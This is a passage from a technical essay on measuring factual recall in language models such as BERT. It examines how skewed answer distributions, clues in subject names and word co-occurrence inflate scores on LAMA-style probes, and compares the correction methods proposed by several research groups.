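| LPAQA | 38.1% | 6.36% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 13.52% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 16.47% | 23.1% |

On LAMA, OptiPrompt outscores the hand-written prompts by about 12 points here, compared with 17.5 when the model could choose any word. Roughly 5 points of its original gain therefore seem to come from producing the right kind of word, although some of this may be due to differences between the two groups' methods.

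The rest of the gain is close to the increase in the score that the favourite answer gets alone. That score is 11.2 points higher for OptiPrompt than for the hand-written prompts, and 8.3 points higher for AutoPrompt, which leads the hand-written prompts by 6.8 points on LAMA. Xu and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that OptiPrompt's bias inflates its accuracy by more than 16 points, because BERT-base would have got some of those facts right without the bias, as it does with the hand-written prompts.

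On WIKI-UNI, all four kinds of prompt scored between 19.7% and 23.1%. Less familiar facts cannot explain why the differences are so small, because all the prompts were tested on the same questions. The larger models gave similar results. OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 2.2 points with BERT-large and 2.1 with RoBERTa-large, compared with 12 to 14 points on LAMA. AutoPrompt did slightly worse than the hand-written prompts with both models.

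However, WIKI-UNI may understate improvements in retrieval. A prompt that pushes the model towards "jazz" gains points on LAMA but loses them on WIKI-UNI, where jazz is no more common than any other genre. OptiPrompt came out ahead despite this penalty, and it still led by 1.5 points with BERT-base after Xu and colleagues corrected all the prompts for bias. Together with its gain on hard facts, this suggests that OptiPrompt does help BERT retrieve more facts, but far fewer additional facts than the rise from 31.1% to 48.6% implies. AutoPrompt shows little sign of better retrieval except on relations where the hand-written prompt was a poor fit.

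## How much of the precision drop is lost guessing?

BERT-large scores 13.9 points lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but fewer correct guesses may not account for the whole drop. A model that recalls facts with common answers better than facts with rare ones would also lose precision when the answers are uniform. WIKI-UNI also contains different facts, which may be harder. A little algebra helps to separate these explanations.

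### Precision as a weighted average

In a relation with $K$ possible answers, let $p(o)$ be the share of the facts that have answer $o$, and let $r(o)$ be the per-answer recall, the share of those facts that the model gets right. The model's precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \sum_o p(o)\, r(o)$$

On a uniform-answer set every share is $1/K$, so precision is the plain average of the recalls. Subtracting that average from the precision on the skewed set gives

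$$\text{drop} = \sum_o \left(p(o) - \frac{1}{K}\right) r(o)$$

The term in brackets is positive for answers with more than an equal share of the facts and negative for answers with less. These terms add up to zero, so a model with the same recall for every answer loses nothing. The drop is positive only if recall tends to be higher for common answers. (In statistical terms, it is $K$ times the covariance between an answer's share and its recall.)

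The formula assumes that both sets contain the same answers and that the facts for each answer are equally hard in both, so $r(o)$ is the same. Either assumption may be false for LAMA and WIKI-UNI, but the drop is hard to interpret even when both are true.

### Four models and one skewed relation

Suppose that in a native-language relation, French is the answer to 70% of the questions, and English, German and Italian to 10% each. Four invented models take the test:

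- The constant guesser always answers "French".
- The even recaller knows half of the facts for each language and gets the rest wrong.
- The part-time guesser knows 20% of the facts for each language and answers "French" whenever it lacks the fact.
- The uneven recaller knows 80% of the facts about French speakers and 30% of the others, and has no habit of falling back on "French".

| Model | Recall, French | Recall, each other language | Skewed set | Uniform set | Drop |
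|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guesser | 100% | 0% | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Even recaller | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Part-time guesser | 100% | 20% | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| Uneven recaller | 80% | 30% | 65% | 42.5% | 22.5 points |

The uneven recaller loses more than a third of its score without guessing anything, so a drop alone does not prove guessing. A model might recall facts with common answers better if, for example, an encyclopedia covers French speakers more fully than speakers of the other languages.

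The drop can also understate guessing. On the skewed set, 56 of the part-time guesser's 76 points come from lucky guesses, which are right for 80% of the French speakers, who make up 70% of the set. Its score falls by only 36 points, to 40, on the uniform set, because a quarter of the people there speak French and guessing still earns it 20 points.

We have to look at their mistakes to tell the part-time guesser from the uneven recaller. On the uniform set, the part-time guesser misses 60% of the questions and answers "French" to every question it misses. If the uneven recaller's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong languages, only about 30% of its mistakes are "French".

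BERT-large's mistakes on WIKI-UNI look more like those of the part-time guesser. At least 30% of them came from overusing a single answer per relation, although most relations in WIKI-UNI have dozens of possible answers. However, a habitual answer raises the LAMA score only if it is often correct, and some of BERT's habitual answers, such as "Christian" in the religion relation, almost never are.

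### Margins over a constant guess

The drop can also be compared with what a constant guesser would lose. The margins and corrected scores below are calculated from the averages that Cao and colleagues published.

| Model and set | Precision | Best constant guess | Margin | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, LAMA | 30.36% | 22.04% | 8.3 points | 10.7% |
| BERT-large, WIKI-UNI | 16.47% | 1.68% | 14.8 points | 15.0% |
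| RoBERTa-large, LAMA | 23.65% | 23.93% | −0.3 points | −0.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, WIKI-UNI | 13.59% | 1.84% | 11.8 points | 12.0% |

Both models have much lower precision on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but they do better there relative to the constant guess. RoBERTa-large's precision is slightly below that of the constant guess on LAMA, but more than seven times that of the constant guess on WIKI-UNI.

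The last column divides the margin by the largest margin possible:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{precision} - \text{constant guess}}{1 - \text{constant guess}}$$

This correction gives 100% to a perfect model and 0% to a constant guesser. The part-time guesser's corrected score is 20% on both the skewed set (6 ÷ 30) and the uniform set (15 ÷ 75), which is exactly the share of facts that the model knows.

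The correction can be badly wrong for a model that does not fall back on the head answer. The even recaller knows half of the facts, but its corrected score is −67% on the skewed set and 33% on the uniform one. The uneven recaller gets −17% and 23%. The penalty is severe when the constant-guess score is large, because the correction assumes that the model would have got that whole score without knowing anything.

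BERT-large's corrected score rises from 10.7% to 15.0%, whereas the part-time guesser's would stay the same. Harder facts on WIKI-UNI can't explain the rise, because they would lower the score. More likely, the answer BERT-large gives most often is often not LAMA's head answer, so the correction subtracts credit for guesses the model never made.

Correcting the averages also gives a different result from correcting each relation and then averaging. On the musical genre relation, BERT-base scored 0.8% and a constant guess scored 55.4%, which gives a corrected score of −122%. A few relations like this would lower the average a lot. The WIKI-UNI figures are much less sensitive to the choice of correction because there is little to subtract.

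### Weighting LAMA's answers equally

The formula for the drop suggests a simpler test that needs no second set of facts. Precision on a uniform-answer set is the average of the per-answer recalls, and Jiang and colleagues calculated this average from LAMA itself. The table compares their LAMA results with WIKI-UNI scores from Wang and colleagues for BERT-base and from Cao and colleagues for the other two rows.

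| Model | LAMA, usual score | LAMA, answers weighted equally | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 22.0% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| BERT-base | 31.1% | 22.8% | 14.8% |
| BERT-large | 32.3% | 25.7% | 16.5% |

Only the weights change between the first column and the second. The model answers the same questions with the same words, so harder facts cannot contribute to the drop between these columns, which is 8.3 points for BERT-base and 6.6 for BERT-large.

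From the second column to the third, BERT-base drops another 8.0 points and BERT-large another 9.2. The constant guess drops only half a point, because its precision was already very low. Favouring a common answer therefore explains little of the BERT models' further drop. The rest must come from differences between the two sets' facts and answers, or between the research groups' methods.

By this calculation, the skew in LAMA's answers accounts for about half of BERT-base's drop and about two-fifths of BERT-large's. The split is approximate because Cao and colleagues, who tested WIKI-UNI, got LAMA scores one or two points lower than Jiang and colleagues did. With Cao and colleagues' LAMA score for BERT-large as the starting point, the drop would be 13.9 points, and the skew would account for 6.6 of them, or nearly half.

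Lost guesses of common answers probably don't explain more than this part of the drop. They could explain more only if BERT recalled facts with rare answers better than facts with common ones, which would hide some of the loss. They may well explain less, since some of the 6.6 or 8.3 points could come from BERT recalling facts with common answers better. Petroni and colleagues found a link between precision and how often an answer appears in the training text, but this fits both explanations.

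How much the skew contributes also depends on the prompts. Jiang and colleagues combined up to 40 prompts per relation, with weights they tuned on training facts. Their best combination raised BERT-large's usual score from 32.3% to 43.9%, but its equally weighted score only from 25.7% to 30.7%. The gap between the two scores doubled, from 6.6 to 13.2 points. BERT-base's gap grew from 8.3 to 13.0. Jiang and colleagues note that the tuning counted each training fact once, so it favoured the usual score. A model could therefore show a large or a small drop depending on the prompts, even if the facts it stores stay the same.

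### Are WIKI-UNI's facts harder?

The most obvious difference between the two sets is that WIKI-UNI's facts, unlike LAMA's, may not be linked to Wikipedia text, so BERT may never have seen some of them in training.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, offer evidence that this matters. They tested 32 masked language models, all trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and searched the same text for the subjects, answers and wordings of T-REx facts. They wanted to know how three features of the text affect a model's predictions:

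- whether the text contains the exact sentence that the prompt and answer make together
- which answer occurs most often with the prompt's wording, whatever the subject
- which answer occurs most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the wording

Elazar and colleagues compared cases that were as similar as possible, because the most direct test, retraining the models on altered text, was too expensive for so many models. For instance, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. Using the same subject and the same prompt, they measured how much more often a model predicts the object that appears most often with the subject than the second most frequent one. They also adjusted for the rough number of shared sentences.

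Some prompts were deliberately written to express a different relation, such as "was sold to" instead of "is a product of". A model that takes the prompt's wording into account should change its answer. In one example, the model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

| Feature of the training text | Effect on BERT-base | Effect on BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the exact sentence | 2.95 points | 4.14 points |
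| Most frequent answer with the prompt's wording | 12.42 points | 9.27 points |
| Most frequent answer with the subject | 18.54 points | 19.81 points |

The effect of the prompt's wording supports Cao and colleagues' account of guided guessing. But the words that appear in sentences with the subject had a larger effect, about twice as large for BERT-large. If WIKI-UNI's subjects appear in fewer sentences with their answers than LAMA's do, BERT should give fewer correct answers on WIKI-UNI, even if it treats both sets the same way.

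The word that appears most often with a subject is often the correct answer, so part of the largest effect may be ordinary recall. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they have accounted for everything that influences both the text and the predictions, which nobody can verify. They also did not test WIKI-UNI, so the effects cannot be converted into points of lost precision.

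Elazar and colleagues point out that a good model has to guess when a fact does not appear in its training text, and that it is sensible to guess that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name is Italian. They consider such guessing a fault on T-REx facts, because those facts come from Wikipedia and a model trained on Wikipedia should have learned them. That argument does not apply to facts that BERT may never have seen, so some of its repeated answers on WIKI-UNI may be reasonable guesses.

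The subject's name also overlaps with the answer more often in LAMA (13.0% of facts) than in WIKI-UNI (8.6%). If BERT got all of these facts right by copying from the name, the difference could account for up to 4.4 points of the drop, ignoring differences between relations. Those points would be lost guesses, but they would be unrelated to how common each answer is.

The answers also differ, but WIKI-UNI leaves out the rarest ones, which should make it easier, if anything. This suggests that the added difficulty comes from the subjects.

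Other evidence points the same way but is inconclusive. Wiland and colleagues compared LAMA with their own test, BEAR, on the relations the two tests share, and scored both the same way. The models' scores were closer together on BEAR. Wiland and colleagues suggest that models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT, have an advantage on LAMA because it overlaps with their training text. BERT-base, for example, did very well on LAMA's manufacturer questions and much worse on BEAR's. But BEAR leaves out subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Chevrolet Impala", and these are common among LAMA's manufacturer questions.

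### Subtracting the prompt's preferences

Xu and colleagues instead kept both sets as they were and tried to remove the prompt's bias toward certain answers from the model's predictions. If that bias causes much of the drop, removing it should bring the two scores closer together.

Their method runs each question twice, once normally and once with the subject hidden. Each time, the model's final layer produces a vector for the blank, a list of numbers from which the output layer calculates a score for every word. Xu and colleagues subtract one vector from the other,

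$$v_{\text{corrected}} = v_{\text{subject visible}} - v_{\text{subject hidden}}$$

and pass the result to the output layer. The prediction is the candidate with the highest score. The model's weights do not change, and the method needs no training facts.

The effect is easier to see in terms of probabilities. The output layer is linear, so subtracting the vectors amounts to subtracting the two sets of scores, apart from any constant that the layer adds for each word. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the method ranks each answer $o$ by the ratio

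$$\frac{P(o \mid s, t)}{P(o \mid t)}$$

where $s$ is the subject and $t$ the prompt. An answer does well if seeing the subject makes it much more probable than it was before, even if it is still improbable. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as assuming that all answers were equally likely before the model saw the subject.

Suppose the prompt alone gives London a probability of 40% and Bologna 1%. Adding a name raises Bologna to 20% but leaves London at 40%, so the model would normally answer "London". Dividing each city's probability with the name by its probability without the name gives 1 for London and 20 for Bologna, so the corrected answer is "Bologna". This looks like an improvement, because the name raised only Bologna's probability.

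With the hand-written prompts, the correction lowered every model's score on LAMA and raised it on WIKI-UNI:

| Model | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1% → 32.4% | 20.0% → 24.2% | 17.1 points | 8.2 points |
| BERT-large | 38.7% → 32.2% | 22.6% → 26.1% | 16.1 points | 6.1 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.4% → 30.7% | 20.1% → 24.0% | 16.3 points | 6.7 points |
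| Llama 2 7B | 51.9% → 48.4% | 27.5% → 31.9% | 24.4 points | 16.5 points |

The gains on WIKI-UNI are the more informative half of the result. BERT-base's precision rose by 4.2 points with the same questions and stored information, so answers made likely by the prompt itself must have been displacing correct ones that the model could otherwise have given.

The losses on LAMA are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues think the correction removed points that the models had gained from the prompts' bias. As evidence, they report that with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of the predictions that the correction turned from right to wrong were answers that the prompt alone makes more probable than a uniform distribution would. But the method penalises exactly these answers, so they would dominate the losses whether BERT had guessed or recalled them.

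Subtraction can also remove useful information. Suppose a name raises the probability of London from 40% to 60% and that of Bologna from 1% to 2%. London is 30 times as probable as Bologna, but its probability grew by a factor of 1.5 and Bologna's by a factor of 2, so the corrected answer is "Bologna". If the person was born in London, the method has replaced a correct, well-supported answer with a wrong one.

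The correction also suits WIKI-UNI better than LAMA because it treats all answers as equally likely in advance, which is true of WIKI-UNI by design and false of LAMA. We would expect it to narrow the gap even for a model that reasonably combined each answer's frequency with information from the subject's name. The narrower gap is therefore evidence that common answers had an advantage, but it does not show how many of the lost predictions were guesses.

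Jiang and colleagues had tried a related correction in 2019 because they noticed that BERT predicted the most common answer too often. They added the probability of the subject given the answer to the scores from their combined prompts, which raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. They had tuned the combination on training facts and tested it on LAMA, where favouring common answers improves the score, so the correction could help little.

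### Removing the prompt's favourites from the test

Xu and colleagues also tested their interpretation by running the models with and without the correction on their filtered test sets. These sets leave out the facts whose answers a prompt favours most when the subject is hidden.

As Xu and colleagues removed more favourites, the correction went from lowering LAMA scores to raising them. After they removed the top 32, it raised BERT-base's score by 10.8 points with the LPAQA prompts. On WIKI-UNI, the gain with the hand-written prompts grew from about 4 points to 8.1, because BERT-base's uncorrected score fell while its corrected score stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the correction improves retrieval on LAMA too, but that the improvement does not show on the full test sets.

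However, the filter almost guarantees an improvement. It removes every fact whose answer is a favourite, so the model is wrong whenever it gives one. Discouraging the favourites therefore removes only wrong answers, and simply forbidding the 32 words would also help. The filtered test cannot show whether the correct answers that BERT lost on the full LAMA set had been guesses, because it leaves those questions out.

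It does show that BERT-base had useful information about many of the remaining facts. On WIKI-UNI, the prompt's bias towards certain answers had kept the model from giving the correct answer to at least 8.1% of the remaining questions, averaged over relations. A low score on a uniform-answer set can therefore understate what a model could retrieve.

### What the correction leaves

Part of the gap remains after the correction, and for BERT-base it hardly depends on the prompt.

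| Prompts (BERT-base) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 17.1 points | 8.2 points |
| LPAQA | 18.4 points | 6.7 points |
| AutoPrompt | 23.3 points | 8.7 points |
| OptiPrompt | 26.6 points | 8.4 points |

Before the correction, the gaps differed by up to 9.5 points. Afterwards they were all between 6.7 and 8.7 points, close to the 8.0 points between BERT-base's equally weighted LAMA score and its WIKI-UNI score. Equal weighting reweights LAMA's answers and lets the model choose any word, while the correction changes the predictions and restricts them to suitable candidates. These methods are very different, yet both leave a gap of roughly 8 points, which is reasonable evidence that something other than favoured answers, probably less familiar facts, contributes to the drop.

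The agreement may be partly coincidental, because the correction does not change LAMA's answer distribution. If BERT really is better at recalling facts with common answers, that advantage would still raise its corrected LAMA score.

Llama 2's gap is still much larger, at 16.5 points. The model may have learned many facts about the better-known subjects in LAMA but not about the more obscure subjects in WIKI-UNI. Or the correction may suit Llama 2 less well, because Xu and colleagues had to repeat the subtraction for each token of an answer and use "N/A" for the hidden subject.

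### A cleaner experiment

A better comparison would draw both sets from the same pool of facts. For each relation, researchers could choose answers with plenty of facts, perhaps a hundred each, and record how familiar each fact is likely to be. They could group the facts by Elazar and colleagues' sentence counts, such as 2 to 10 shared sentences or 11 to 100, and use Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is. When Saynova and colleagues used page views to check the 1,209 supposedly known facts for GPT-2 XL, they found 365 whose subjects had so few views that the model had probably not memorised those facts.

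The researchers would then randomly divide each answer's facts between a skewed set and a uniform one, with the same mix of familiar and obscure facts in both. Recall for each answer should be the same in the two sets, apart from sampling noise, so any drop in precision would come from the answer distribution alone. They could also ask every question once, calculate the recall for each answer, and use the formula to work out the model's score under any answer distribution.

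This would remove the doubts about WIKI-UNI's facts, but it still could not distinguish guessing from uneven recall. That requires an estimate of how often the model gives each answer when it has no fact to recall. Invented subjects, which Saynova and colleagues used for a different purpose, could provide one. Let $g(o)$ be the share of invented subjects for which the model answers $o$, and $k(o)$ the share of real facts with that answer that it holds. If the model guesses in the same way about real subjects it knows nothing about, and always answers correctly when it holds the fact, then

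$$r(o) = k(o) + (1 - k(o))\,g(o), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k(o) = \frac{r(o) - g(o)}{1 - g(o)}$$

For example, a model might get 80% of the French speakers right but also answer "French" for 60% of the invented people. By the formula, the model holds an estimated half of those facts (20 ÷ 40). If it gets 30% of the Italian speakers right and answers "Italian" for only 2% of the invented people, the estimate is about 29% (28 ÷ 98). This model's guessing and recall both vary by answer, and the calculation separates them for each one.

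The invented names would have to resemble those of the real speakers being tested, because a French-sounding name makes "French" a better guess. The method also fails when a model gives the same answer whenever it doesn't know the fact. The part-time guesser answers "French" for every invented person and every real French speaker, so its answers don't show which French speakers it knows, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

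Researchers could avoid this difficulty by changing the training text. They could train two copies of a model, leave out of one copy's text every passage that connects certain subjects with their answers, and ask both copies the same questions. The difference in recall would measure how much those passages contributed, and any correct answers from the copy trained without them would be guesses or inferences from other information. Oji and colleagues did something similar with Persian text. Training a model twice is expensive but realistic at BERT's size. Elazar and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa-base for their study, using 83 passes through text from Wikipedia and books.

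## Does a right answer show stored knowledge, and a wrong one its absence?

When every answer is equally common in a test set, a model that always gives the same answer scores low. But a model can still get a question right by using a clue in the subject's name, or by choosing a word that often appears near the subject. It can also get a question wrong even though it has stored the fact.

### Clues in the subject's name

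*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT with a person taking a quiz. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the person correctly says French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a common French name. Asked the same about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the person says Italian. BERT-base gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane, it answered Albanian, Spanish and English.

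To measure how much such clues help, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (short for "unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA. They first deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second step dealt with people's names. The researchers asked BERT about each part of a name separately, with prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". They deleted the original question if its answer was among BERT's top three words for any part of the name. For questions about places, they asked about a city or country instead of a language. This step removed 58% of the native-language questions and 56% of the citizenship questions.

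The scores below are averages over the T-REx and Google-RE relations. E-BERT-replace is a version of BERT-base that receives a vector for the subject, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, instead of the subject's name.

| Model | All questions | Answer not in the name | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

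BERT-base lost 9.0 points, 6.9 of them in the first step. E-BERT-replace lost only 0.9, so the deleted questions were hardly easier than the others for a model without access to the names. BERT's loss therefore comes mostly from the names rather than from a general difference in difficulty.

On the T-REx part alone, Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base with the hand-written prompts scored 9 points above the constant-answer baseline on all questions, but 2 points below it on LAMA-UHN (21.8% against 23.8%). The baseline gained from the filter because it removed questions unevenly, leaving the most frequent answers with a slightly larger share of the remaining questions.

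Removing helpful names therefore does not remove the advantage of common answers. Poerner and colleagues treat a correct answer as sufficient evidence of knowledge if neither part of the name suggests it. But a model that always answers "French" would also get such questions right when the answer is French. To rule out both shortcuts, a test needs balanced answers as well as unhelpful names.

The model's low score is partly due to the prompts, so the result does not mean that it stores no facts beyond those a constant guess would get right. BERT-base scored 28.7% on LAMA-UHN with LPAQA's prompts and 38.4% with OptiPrompt, although tuned prompts can also favour common answers.

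The filter also deletes some questions it should keep and keeps some it should delete. BERT may well have stored Jean Marais's native language, but the filter deletes the question because BERT could have guessed the answer. Other clues remain, because the second step covers only people and checks each part of a name separately. For example, the word "football" in an organisation's name still suggests that the organisation belongs to FIFA.

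### The right kind of answer

Many of BERT's wrong answers are the wrong kind of word, and examples can correct this. For each LAMA question, Cao and colleagues randomly chose ten other facts from the same relation, none with the same answer, and placed them before the question. BERT-large's precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. Its answer changed from wrong to right on 11.81% of the questions and from right to wrong on 5.94%.

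To test whether the examples had helped BERT retrieve facts, the researchers first identified the type of answer each relation needs. They traced the answers up through Wikidata's categories and chose the narrowest category that covered more than 80% of them, such as "city" for place of birth. They then ranked the correct answer only against other candidates of that type.

This in-type rank rose for 33.05% of the questions, fell for 31.47% and stayed the same for 35.47%. The mean reciprocal rank within the type rose only from 0.491 to 0.494. The examples helped BERT predict a city when the answer was a city, but they did not help it predict the right one.

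The citizenship relation shows the effect most clearly. With the examples, the share of predictions of the right type rose by 84 points and precision by 43. Every newly correct answer replaced one of the wrong type. For employers, the share of right-type predictions rose by 99 points but precision by only 12, so narrowing the answer to a business helped much less.

A wrong answer to the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that BERT lacks the fact, since ten facts about other people can be enough to correct it. The in-type ranks also cast doubt on some of the right answers. Facts about other people should not affect which country is the best answer for this person, yet the correct answer's rank among answers of the same type changed for nearly two-thirds of the questions. Some of these changes may have been far down the list, where they hardly matter, but if BERT had firmly stored most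 of the facts, we would expect more of the correct answers to keep their rank.

Once a model has candidates of the right type, it may need surprisingly little information to choose among them. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, compared BERT-base with fastText, a much simpler system. FastText gives each word a single vector, which stays the same in every sentence. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia and chose the candidate $o$ whose vector was most similar to that of the subject $s$:

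$$\text{similarity}(s, o) = \frac{v_s \cdot v_o}{\lVert v_s\rVert\,\lVert v_o\rVert}$$

The prompt does not appear in this formula, so fastText's only information about the relation comes from the candidate list. If the lists for place of birth and place of death were the same, it would give each person the same city for both.

FastText nevertheless scored 41.2% on LAMA, compared with 39.6% for BERT-base with the same candidates. On LAMA-UHN, fastText scored 33.4% and BERT 30.7%. FastText's answers were also more varied. It used 119 of the 151 possible answers in an average relation, while BERT used 85. When Dufter and colleagues left out the facts with each relation's most frequent answer, BERT's score fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%.

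FastText beat BERT only with vocabularies of 500,000 entries or more. With BERT's own vocabulary of about 30,000, it scored 26.9%. A small vocabulary splits most names into pieces, and averaging the vectors of the pieces works badly. BERT's score hardly depended on the number of pieces, so BERT must combine them better. BERT can also often work out the type of answer from the prompt, whereas fastText needs the list.

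The comparison shows that a system can score about 40% with typed querying without using the prompt. It does not prove that BERT only matches associated words, because two systems can get similar scores by different methods.

So a model also needs more than information about the subject to store a fact. A vector for the browser Safari that is close to the vector for Apple contains information about Safari in particular, but it does not distinguish between Apple making Safari, buying it and competing with it. To store the fact that Apple makes Safari, a model must link the two through the right relation.

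### Words that appear together

BERT seems to rely heavily on simple associations of this kind. In Elazar and colleagues' 2022 study of training text, the word that appears most often with the subject had the largest effect on BERT's predictions, at 18 to 20 points.

The estimate varied little between training runs. Across 25 versions of BERT-base that differed only in their random starting weights and training data order, the effect averaged 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In untrained models with random weights, the effect was close to zero.

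Ordinary recall might explain part of the effect, but a simulated model that always answered correctly showed an effect of just 0.23 points. Elazar and colleagues attribute this low figure to the design of their comparison, which also includes prompts that express other relations.

The result may not apply to every masked language model. In a RoBERTa-base model that the researchers trained on the same text as BERT, words near the subject had an effect of only 5.8 points, compared with 16.6 for the answer most often found with the prompt's wording. The researchers suggest that the cause may be BERT's second training task, which uses pairs of sentences and isn't part of RoBERTa's training.

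The effects also differ greatly between relations. These are averages for the 25 versions of BERT-base:

| Relation | Effect of the word most often found with the subject |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 57.7 points |
| Capital of | 57.6 points |
| Continent | 50.8 points |
| Field of work | 2.0 points |
| Place of birth | 1.9 points |
| Occupation | 0.0 points |

The figure for "capital of" matters because this relation seemed to offer some of the best evidence of stored facts. But a model can complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" just because the two words often appear together. BERT also answers "France" after "Paris is not the capital of", but this doesn't show whether it stores the fact, because a model could store it and still ignore the word "not". A better test is a prompt about another relation whose correct answer is a different country.

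A small effect is not evidence of recall either. Elazar and colleagues note that a model may show little effect because it has stored few facts in that relation or uses another shortcut.

### What differs inside the model

If recall and guessing use different parts of a model, researchers could tell them apart without relying only on the answers. Saynova and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They sorted predictions into four groups:

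- **Generic text:** the model continues a Wikipedia sentence with something other than a fact.
- **Guesswork:** the answer is of the right type but is not among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases.
- **Heuristics:** the model is consistent about an invented subject, and the researchers can identify one shortcut that explains the answer.
- **Exact recall:** the answer is correct and consistent, no known shortcut explains it, and the subject is well known.

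The researchers then used causal tracing, which measures how much each part of a model contributes to a prediction. The method disrupts the model's representation of the subject, which makes the original prediction less probable. It then restores one internal state at a time and records how much of the lost probability returns.

The most important states for exact recall were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. For generic text and guesswork, they were in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. No single position was decisive for heuristics.

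A second experiment blocked the direct flow of information from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt, nine layers at a time. The probability of the prediction fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, so exact recall depended most on the subject.

Saynova and colleagues combined 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average tracing result looked like exact recall, even though two-thirds of the sample did not involve recall. Earlier studies that traced all correct predictions together could therefore have mistaken the pattern of some predictions for the pattern of all of them.

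The patterns also help classify individual predictions. A small neural network given only the tracing results identified the right group 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but this is far from reliable enough to confirm that a model has stored a particular fact.

There are other reasons for caution. Some of the differences may reflect how familiar the name is, because the exact-recall cases involve famous subjects and the heuristic ones invented subjects. The results also changed with the probability of the prediction. The strict rules left few facts to study, and GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall came from only 191 facts.

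### Facts a model holds but does not produce

Besides giving right answers without stored facts, a model can give wrong answers about facts it has stored. Some of the evidence for this comes from BERT.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote and collected 328 prompts for 38 relations from T-REx, nearly nine per relation. They used typed querying. In the 31 relations where each subject has one answer, BERT-large's results depended heavily on how many of the prompts had to work:

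| Requirement | Share of facts |
|---|---|
| At least one prompt gives the right answer | 65.7% |
| LAMA's own prompt gives the right answer | 48.1% |
| Every prompt gives the right answer | 29.5% |

The true share of stored facts could lie anywhere in this range or outside it. The first figure includes a fact if any of several guesses is right, while the last can exclude a fact because of one awkward prompt. Consistent answers can also be guesses. A model that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent and would score about 23% in every row. BERT-large gave the same answer to two prompts 48.1% of the time even on facts it never got right.

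The fact may also be easier to find in an earlier layer of the model. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, trained a separate output layer for each layer of BERT-base, because the original works only with the last. The intermediate layers contributed 17–60% of the knowledge they found. For about 7% of relation types, BERT did best at an intermediate layer. But counting facts from twelve layers gives twelve chances at a right answer, so some of the extra facts may be luck.

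*BERT-kNN* (2020) adds a search of Wikipedia to BERT, which raised precision on LAMA by about ten points. BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it had already seen much of the text the search found. The paper concludes that BERT's knowledge is mainly guesswork. The result shows that seeing a fact in training does not guarantee recall, but not whether BERT failed to store those facts or failed to retrieve them.

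Calderon and colleagues designed a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate these two failures. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each:

- Two test encoding, or whether the model can reproduce the fact in its original context. The model sees the Wikipedia passage up to the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question.
- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask for the object and two for the subject, with different wordings.
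- Four test recognition by offering the same questions with multiple-choice answers.

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected eight responses to each question. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, and as known only if the model passes all four recall questions.

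By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the facts, so most of their errors were recall failures. Size mattered more for encoding than for recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model, while recall failures became more common.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each question. It will pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. This would look like a large recall problem even though every question was equally easy. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller. Still, a fairer comparison would require the same number of successes for encoding and recall.

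The passage may also help a model work out the answer. When Cao and colleagues placed retrieved text before LAMA's questions, BERT-large's precision rose from 30.36% to 35.66% even with the answer masked in that text. The gain came mainly where BERT could reconstruct the masked word. To avoid this, WikiProfile uses only answers that a language model judged hard to guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma model failed on 85% of the facts, which suggests that the answers are not easy to infer from the passages, though a stronger model might infer more.

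Other results are harder to explain by definitions or clues. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the obscure ones. The same four questions defined recall for both groups, so the strict definition alone cannot explain the difference.

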